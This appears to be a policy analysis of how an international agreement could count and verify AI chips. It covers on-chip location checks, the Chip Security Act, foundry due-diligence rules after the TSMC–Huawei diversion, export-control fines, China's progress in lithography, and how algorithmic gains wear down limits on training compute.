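The system would be cheap, with estimated costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the highest annual estimate equals the price of about 400 chips. But the system works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it could not detect chips in a warehouse or in a data centre cut off from the internet.

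### Why everything depends on the key

A timed answer shows where a chip's private key is, which may not be where the chip is. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, and leaves a computer in Singapore to relay messages. The round trip through fibre adds at least 26 milliseconds, which reveals that the chip has moved. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the computer in Singapore can sign the answer itself in a millisecond, and the register will show the chip in Singapore for years.

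Attackers might get a chip's signing key by cutting into the chip, measuring its power use while it signs, or finding a flaw in its firmware. Physical attacks are slow. If a skilled team needed a day for each chip, it would take more than 270 years to attack 100,000 chips. A firmware flaw would be far worse, because the same attack might work on every chip of that model.

The H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, an American security standard for protecting cryptographic keys, at Level 2 out of four, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs, but chips don't have to erase their keys automatically in response to tampering until Level 3. Visible signs help only if someone examines the chip, and inspectors can't reach a smuggled one.

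Avellar and Grunewald propose a physical check in which the government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already remove broken chips routinely. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. A courier could still meet the deadline by flying one chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon, but moving dozens at once, through customs both ways, would be much riskier.

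### What exists so far

Ansari sorts 20 hardware measures into four grades of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The measures a treaty would need most, including tamper-proof counting of operations and enforcement built into the chip, are among the least mature in Ansari's assessment. Tamper-proof counting falls in the third grade, "requires R&D", which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes.

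In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, thought that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counting from early 2024, that puts widespread use between 2029 and 2032. But 2029 already looks unachievable, because in April 2026 Ansari still could not point to a working prototype of on-chip counting.

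Location checks have moved much faster, because they can use keys that chips already have. After researchers built a rough prototype on the H100, Nvidia launched optional tracking software for data-centre owners, later called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

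On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department.

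This is the first large-scale use of location checks on AI chips, but 100,000 recent GPUs are only about 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The tool also works only if the customer runs it. A smuggler wouldn't install it, so a smuggled chip would show up only as a gap between what Nvidia sold a company and what that company's data centres report. Finding such gaps would still be useful. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

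### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on these features is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, *S. 1705* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version unanimously in March 2026. Supporters have since tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, cited sources who expected the Senate's defence bill to include it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another. In mid-November the act was still under negotiation, with a final text expected in December.

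The most detailed recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. It would give the commerce secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered AI chip that is exported or changes hands abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted. It could be a location check using landmark servers, a periodic audit at the customer's site, or a statement from a trusted American company that all the chips are accounted for. The requirement could vary by region and by company.

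So the act might not put anything into a chip. An August 2025 version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required every exported chip to permit location verification. The June text leaves the choice to the secretary, doesn't direct the secretary to require kill switches, and doesn't mandate location checks that need hardware changes. It exempts foundries unless they also design the chip, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. The secretary could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

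*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal experience, makes two fair criticisms of the March version. The audits are "periodic", and owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The deadlines are also long. The original bill required basic mechanisms within 180 days, but the later version allows a year. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment, and only if the secretary chose to require them.

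The act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants to require this record because it could later help verify a treaty. It would be a useful start, but China would be very unlikely to accept a record that left out every chip in the United States.

### Security, cost and lost sales

Nvidia's main objection is security. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against licences, because an attacker could license any chip by stealing the authority's signing key, or stop all the chips by disabling its service. The argument is much weaker against location checks, which only require a chip to sign a number. An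 attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the timings, but that is a smaller risk.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account. Its decision weeks later to make its own tool compulsory is better evidence that tracking cooperative customers is practical, but it is little evidence that tracking would work against a government trying to defeat the system.

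The association also fears lost exports. Three companies that develop location technology disagreed in a letter to Congress, saying that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). These companies would profit from the bill, so their forecast deserves as much caution as the industry's. The effect probably depends on the feature. A customer in Malaysia might accept a location check in return for a quicker licence but would have good reason to avoid a chip that Washington could switch off, especially if Huawei offered one without that feature. An agreement that put the same features in Chinese and American chips would remove that reason to choose Huawei.

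### The back-door dispute

China complains that such features could give the United States back doors, or hidden ways into a chip. VietnamStar reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia denies that its chips have back doors, and there is no public evidence that they do, but a buyer can't easily check a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Some of the complaint concerns features that are not hidden. Fleet Intelligence supplies location records to an American government agency, and a licence that Washington could refuse to renew would be an off switch by design.

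A treaty would therefore need features that neither side could secretly control. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on published security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that American and Chinese engineers could examine every circuit in it. This is realistic for a small separate processor but not for Nvidia's main chip, because the company wouldn't hand over the design. Since all data would pass through the guarantee processor, it might also block a secret signal meant to trigger something hidden in the main chip.

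Even if rival governments designed the chips jointly, they would still have to decide who issues the licences. Requiring both governments' signatures on each licence would let either one shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign, while requiring only one signature would let each keep its own chips running after breaking the agreement. Location checks are the feature that rivals could most easily share, because each side could run its own landmark servers and neither could use the checks to stop a chip.

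Each side would also want proof that the finished chips match the agreed design. Monitors could take chips at random from a plant's sealed output, test whether opening the enclosure really erases the key, and strip some of the guarantee processors to compare their circuits with the plans. If the supplier had altered 5 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, those 60 would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a government. Chinese buyers could pick their chips at random from the same stock as everyone else, to stop a supplier from tampering only with chips bound for China.

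Random testing is good at finding chips that differ from the others but often misses a flaw they all share. A hidden circuit that activates only on a secret signal would pass every ordinary test. Stripping a chip to inspect it might not reveal the circuit either, because some changes to transistors leave the wiring looking the same.

The United States would have the same problem with chips that Huawei designs and Chinese plants make. American monitors would want to watch the final test, see each key enter the register and take their own samples. Ansari argues that features like these should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip is completely tamper-proof. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres to check the enclosures. A state with its own fabs could also make some chips without these features, and testing the declared chips would not reveal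 them.

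## Can chipmakers be relied on to do the monitoring?

Serial numbers, keys and production counts all begin as a company's own records, such as ASML's machine logs, TSMC's order books and Nvidia's customer lists. Inspectors can check those records but couldn't replace them without keeping a parallel set inside every plant. Any agreement would therefore rely on private firms. Export law already requires them to check their buyers, and the biggest known failure of those checks happened at TSMC.

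### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to any firm that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service. TSMC's fabs use American machines, so Huawei could no longer order from TSMC openly. Huawei passed its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which gave them to TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by TechSpot. The resulting dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

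John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million and dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the alleged total at more than two million chips. The two figures are consistent if, for example, a wafer cost $10,000 and yielded 50 working dies, since $500 million would then buy 2.5 million dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so this would be enough for 1.25 million 910Cs, about twice as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

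Counting wafers wouldn't have caught this, because Sophgo received everything TSMC made for it and a material balance at the fab would have shown nothing missing. The lies were about what the dies could do and who would use them.

In October 2024 analysts at TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or finer that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

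American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, which is why Reuters' unnamed sources said TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. In August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, Moolenaar still described that penalty as "potential".

### The rule for foundries

The Commerce Department's main response was a due diligence rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau runs American export controls. Since 2023 it had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it found several ways round that advice:

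- Some AI chips exceed the legal speed limits with fewer than 50 billion transistors.
- A customer could order a smaller die from the foundry and pay another company to build it into a faster package.
- Contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and a foundry that did read the file might still struggle to judge the chip's speed.

The last point is also a problem for treaty monitors who want to identify AI chips from their masks, because designers would first have to agree to the check.

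Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer is a restricted data-centre AI chip, which needs a licence for export to anywhere in the world. The foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm |
|---|---|
| A designer that the bureau has approved, or that qualifies as "authorised" | The chip is below the legal limits for AI chips |
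| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| A packaging company on the bureau's approved list | The same |

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a 600-square-millimetre die counts as having 54 billion transistors, whatever the customer says. A Chinese designer like Sophgo could not have qualified as approved or authorised, and a large die meant to be used with HBM would have failed the transistor test. The rule would therefore have blocked Sophgo's orders, provided TSMC knew who owned the company.

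Authorised designers are headquartered in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries and have no parent company in China. They fill in a questionnaire about, for example, whether a freight company is named as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Every quarter the foundry reports the answers to the bureau, along with which products each designer bought and how many.

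The reports foundries already file amount to a small production register, but they leave out the chips that would be most important to count under a treaty. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, which together design nearly all the AI chips made outside China. This exemption makes sense in a rule meant to catch front companies, but an agreement to count AI chips would have to extend the reports to all designers.

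### Eighteen months of doubt

The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, for its worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the foundry rule's legal basis, allowing TSMC to ship advanced chips to unvetted intermediaries in third countries again. Moolenaar, a Republican, raised the same problem three weeks later. As far as the committee knew, however, TSMC and the other foundries had kept following the rule.

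If Moolenaar is right, the foundries spent more than a year making checks that the law may not have required. TSMC faced a possible billion-dollar fine, which was a good reason to be careful. A treaty couldn't rely on that caution, which might fade once the case is settled.

The bureau closed the gap on 19 November 2026. The new regulation formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation also tightens the foundry rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in countries that need a licence to buy AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries. Foundries must also check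 whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

The change worries some of the companies that have to do the checking. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the bureau has sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies elsewhere, and that South Korean packagers and Samsung's foundry may lose business as a result.

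### What a violation costs

On 11 February 2026 the American chip-tool maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which is on the US Entity List. The allegations also covered the company's South Korean subsidiary, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that the 56 shipments were worth about $126 million, and that the fine was the legal maximum and the second highest in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

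Dibble and McBride (2026) explain in *Export Enforcement Update* that the bureau rejected a defence based on "substantial transformation", the idea that enough work abroad turns an American product into a foreign one. They also note that Applied Materials had a long-standing relationship with the Chinese customer. The Justice Department had been investigating since 2022, so the case took more than three years to settle.

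Other firms have paid much less in proportion to what they sold.

| Firm | What it shipped | Value | Fine | Fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking tools to SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch | Tiny sensors and similar devices to Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Seagate | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
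| TSMC | Dies that reached Huawei | About $500 million | None announced by August 2026 | – |

The Bosch figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The case shows that a German company can be liable under American law for goods it made outside the United States.

A firm that considered only the money would compare its profit with the fine it expects:

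chance of detection needed to deter = profit margin ÷ (fine ÷ value of sale)

At a 50 per cent margin, the maximum fine deters only if the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. Epoch AI's middle guess is that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, so the expected fine would only equal the profit. A fine in the same proportion to sales as Seagate's wouldn't remove the profit even if detection were certain. Most firms care about more than this calculation, and many violations come from carelessness, where the fine mainly affects how much a firm spends on checks. But for a large chipmaker, fines on this scale are a modest cost.

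Applied Materials also received a suspended denial order, which would cut it off from American exports if it took effect. That is a much bigger threat than a fine, but it would be hard to carry out against TSMC because Nvidia, Apple and most other American chip designers depend on TSMC's fabs.

### What firms see, and whom they answer to

A chipmaker loses a sale when it refuses a customer, but it faces consequences for accepting a bad one only if somebody finds out. How much the refusal costs depends on how busy the plant is. A firm with a full CoWoS line can give the slot to the next customer in the queue, but one with a half-empty fab loses the revenue. Firms will therefore probably be better monitors during a shortage than after it.

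The law can also discourage chipmakers from monitoring. The Congressional Research Service notes that a "knowledge" standard limits firms' liability for what happens to their exports. Firms must ask some questions when they see official warning signs, but learning more also increases their risk of liability. The foundry rule handles this better because a foundry must treat a chip as restricted if it doesn't know what the chip is.

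Each firm also sees only its own part of the chain, as the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with a possible 50,000 missing GPUs, shows. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the sequence:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
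- In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.

The criminal investigation is still open, and the statement doesn't cover what Nvidia had noticed on its own. But Nvidia's records seem to have been most useful once a government with other information asked for them.

Firms also have to obey governments that want different things. Taiwan plans five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. China's competition regulator, by contrast, can approve a merger on the condition that a chip company keeps supplying Chinese customers and treats them like everyone else. The Congressional Research Service reports that terms set in 2020 oblige Nvidia to let Chinese buyers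 purchase a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken those terms.

### Making firms better monitors

Higher fines are the simplest remedy, but they work only if someone finds the violations. Applied Materials' settlement requires two audits of its export checks, but both are internal. Outside audits would be more convincing. One cheap method, which TechInsights has already demonstrated, is to buy chips and take them apart. A sample of a hundred chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. This works well for diversions as large as Huawei's, where a TSMC die was in a main product, but badly for small ones, because the sample might not include a diverted part.

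Legal protection for firms that report suspicious customers would help with their reluctance to know too much. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law shields them from lawsuits by the customers they report. A foundry that reports a customer on suspicion has less protection and might lose the customer. CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act, the American bill on location checks, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Legal protection would make that duty easier to carry out. It should cover employees too, since a packaging engineer may be the first to see HBM being combined with a die that the customer ordered for something else.

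Governments can also require records before allowing a sale. Under a January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, the exporter must certify how many units it has shipped in the United States and show that the sale won't delay American orders (Federal Register, 2026). A treaty would offer roughly the same bargain, permission to sell in exchange for production data.

But the bureau may not have enough staff to read the quarterly reports. CSIS considers it under-resourced and recommends more staff, officials posted in countries that smugglers use, and more checks on buyers abroad.

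### Could firms report to an international body?

ASML, TSMC and Nvidia could probably report quantities, serial numbers and buyers to an international body if their governments required it by law. Commercial contracts usually allow disclosures required by law. The foundry rule also offers a way to deal with confidentiality in advance, since it requires designers who want authorised status to let the foundry pass on their details. A treaty could require the same consent for every AI chip order.

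Voluntary reporting would reveal less. In 2021, when the Commerce Department asked chipmakers for supply chain data, TSMC responded but said it had left out customer-specific information.

| Firm | What it could report | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Serial number and site of each machine | Operating logs reveal how much its customers produce |
| TSMC | Wafers and working dies for each AI design | Customers' secrets, and its own yields |
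| Nvidia | Chips sold, their IDs and the first buyer | Later resales, which it may never hear about |

Chipmakers' reports should give only quantities and identities, which are all that a count needs, and leave out designs and process recipes. American export controls cover technical data as well as goods, so Nvidia could need a licence to show a chip's design to an inspector from China.

Firms would also worry about who else reads the reports. American law entitles the leaders of certain congressional committees to any information the Commerce Department collects under its export rules. In the letter about the foundry rule, Warren used this right to ask for every quarterly report that foundries had filed since May 2025, with the customer questionnaires. A Taiwanese company might accept such disclosure within a government it depends on but still refuse to report to an agency in which China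 has a vote.

Under arms control agreements, companies usually report to their own government, which passes the figures to an international body, as chemical plants do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This avoids most conflicts with home law, but the international body would then get its figures from the states it is meant to check. The problem is worse in China, where the government could hide production by telling SMIC and Huawei what to report, and where American officials have already had trouble inspecting licensed buyers. Monitors can check figures from TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML against one another because these companies answer to different governments, but China's supply chain is under a single government, so monitors there would need to be inside the plants.

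## How long would control of the supply chain last?

An agreement can use ASML, TSMC and the HBM makers as enforcement points only while other countries can't replace them. China is trying to, and SMIC already makes advanced chips without EUV machines, which the Netherlands won't let ASML sell to it. Control over production also weakens as the stock of AI chips already sold grows and developers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computing.

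### Fine patterns without EUV

One pass through the best DUV machine is too coarse for the finest layers of a modern processor. With k₁ at its theoretical minimum of 0.25, the Rayleigh formula gives a line 36 nanometres wide (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). With gaps of the same width, the lines are 72 nanometres apart, centre to centre, and in practice fabs manage about 80. Yet Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found wires only 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre. SMIC makes that chip on N+3, its most advanced process.

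SMIC closes the gap with a method called self-aligned patterning. The machine prints a row of ridges 80 nanometres apart. The fab coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for each ridge, so the walls are 40 nanometres apart. Repeating the process with the walls as the ridges gives lines 20 nanometres apart. The method makes only regular stripes, so the fab has to cut them into circuits with further exposures, each lined up with the last to within a few nanometres.

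A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate that Chinese fabs therefore spend one and a half to two times as many machine hours on each wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

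Low yields hurt AI chips most because their dies are large. If defects fall on a wafer at random, then:

share of working dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, assuming that 70 per cent of the dies work. The same density of defects gives these yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Working dies |
|---|---|---|
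| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Each die in the Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| Each die in the Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Largest dies, such as the H100's | 800 | 12% |

This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of 665 square millimetres in last year's 910C, many of them made by TSMC, to two of 400 in the 950, which relies much more on SMIC. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for data-centre AI chips. But Epoch AI thinks SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3, and expects Huawei to ship over a million 950s this year. Huawei and the Chinese government seem willing to bear the cost of yields that would ruin an ordinary foundry.

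Repeated exposure also takes time. JP Morgan estimates, reported by Tom's Hardware, put the time from blank wafer to finished package at about eight months for an Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

### SMIC and Huawei in late 2026

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process from around 2020 and half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next two processes could reach about 138 and 164 million, but only with more exposures, higher costs and less room for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the 5-nanometre class before 2030.

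SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter, when it raised its prices and took in more than $3 billion for the first time, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Most of that business has little to do with Ascend chips, which need few wafers. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at a 35 per cent yield about 50 of them work. If each of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects this year used two such dies, Huawei would need about 60,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to make that many advanced wafers every month in 2026, and 80,000 a month in 2027. The shortage of HBM limits Huawei much more than the supply of wafers does.

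The know-how is also spreading to other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+3 and its predecessor to another foundry, Hua Hong. Huawei is adding two fabs of its own, which Tom's Hardware says could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, under 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Huawei has brought its next Ascend chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. But Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950.

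The range widens after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but 60 to 90 per cent of all the AI computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025.

### Lithography machines made in China

The fabs that make these chips use mostly Dutch machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 of the 129 immersion DUV machines that ASML shipped in 2024, and that China has several hundred in all. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site.

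China has now started to make its own immersion lithography machines. In July, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters, citing one unnamed source, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing them. The company has taken in teams from two older lithography firms, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Output is low for mass production. James puts it at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. All About Industries reports plans for about 20 in 2027 and compares the design to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. At 20 a year, China would need four and a half years to build as many machines as it bought in 2024.

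EUV is much further off. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light but has yet to make a working chip. Huawei coordinates the effort, which involves thousands of engineers, according to Asia Times. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project told Reuters 2030 was more realistic.

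In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still unsolved. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source last year. Because each exposure needs a certain amount of light, a 15-watt source would take more than 60 times as long per exposure as ASML's.

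Even with a finished light source, China would still need mirrors, the rest of the machine and a fab with experience using it. ASML sent its first prototype EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume only around 2019. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it. Even so, Epoch AI's judgement that China is unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030 looks sound, and volume production could come several years later.

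### Did export controls cause this?

Some observers think the controls backfired. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), another *Global Times* article, reports that SMIC's third-quarter profit more than doubled from a year earlier and that China accounted for 90.8 per cent of its revenue. The industry observers it cites call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. State media have an interest in that conclusion, but the commercial logic is sound. Chinese AI companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy someone else's, and their money pays for SMIC to improve.

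Fedasiuk and Torres blame the gaps in the controls instead. The Netherlands didn't expand its licensing of advanced immersion machines until September 2024, about two years after the main American rules, and Chinese fabs stocked up in the meantime. Huawei also got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder, and Chinese firms bought millions of HBM stacks before the ban. Fedasiuk and Torres want to restrict machines by what they can do, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose, refuse sales to all of China, and stop ASML from servicing machines that can make advanced chips.

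Tight export controls do not seem to be the main cause of China's progress in chipmaking. If they were, China should have made more progress where controls were tighter. The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales since 2019, and China has a prototype EUV machine but has made no chips with it. China's advanced chips depend on immersion machines, which were easy to buy for years. The argument that controls backfire explains demand better, since SMIC would have struggled to sell 7-nanometre AI chips to customers who could order from TSMC.

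Before the controls, Huawei ordered chips from TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner note that it was one of TSMC's largest customers until late 2020 and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process. Without controls, Huawei's AI chips would probably still come from Taiwan, and China would have more and better chips than it has now. But monitors at TSMC could have counted the chips made there. The controls have reduced China's computing power but also moved its chip production to plants that outsiders can't see into.

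### Three kinds of decay

**Rival supply.** Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia, which makes sense for a commercial race, but a ban on large training runs depends on absolute numbers. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, Huawei's output for this year could on paper repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week. In practice it would take much longer, because half of the chips have slow memory and the Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Still, export controls can't cap the domestic supply of a country that can make a million H100-equivalents a year.

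Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia this year exceeds the 20 million that all companies had sold by the end of 2025. An agreement that starts counting in January 2027 will therefore have to account for more than twice as much computing power as one that started a year earlier. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, in response to the view that old chips matter less as new ones dwarf them. If chips fail at the 0.45 per cent a year that technicians recorded in one Nvidia cluster, a hidden stock of 100,000 would still have about 97,800 working chips after five years.

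**Better algorithms.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year:

computing needed after t years = computing needed today ÷ 3^t

Suppose some dangerous ability needs exactly 10^24 FLOP today, which is the MIRI draft's limit on training, and a violator has 16 H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored.

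| Years from now | Computing needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 390 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 130 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days | 43 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 14 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 5 |

About two months after the last row, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the draft requires no approval. The agreement could lower its limits, but keeping the two-year margin after four years would mean cutting the 16-chip limit to a fifth of one H100, which would cover the better gaming cards. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

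The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of average progress. Another such jump on top of the trend would bring the run in the table below 10^22 after about two and a half years instead of just over four. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress further.

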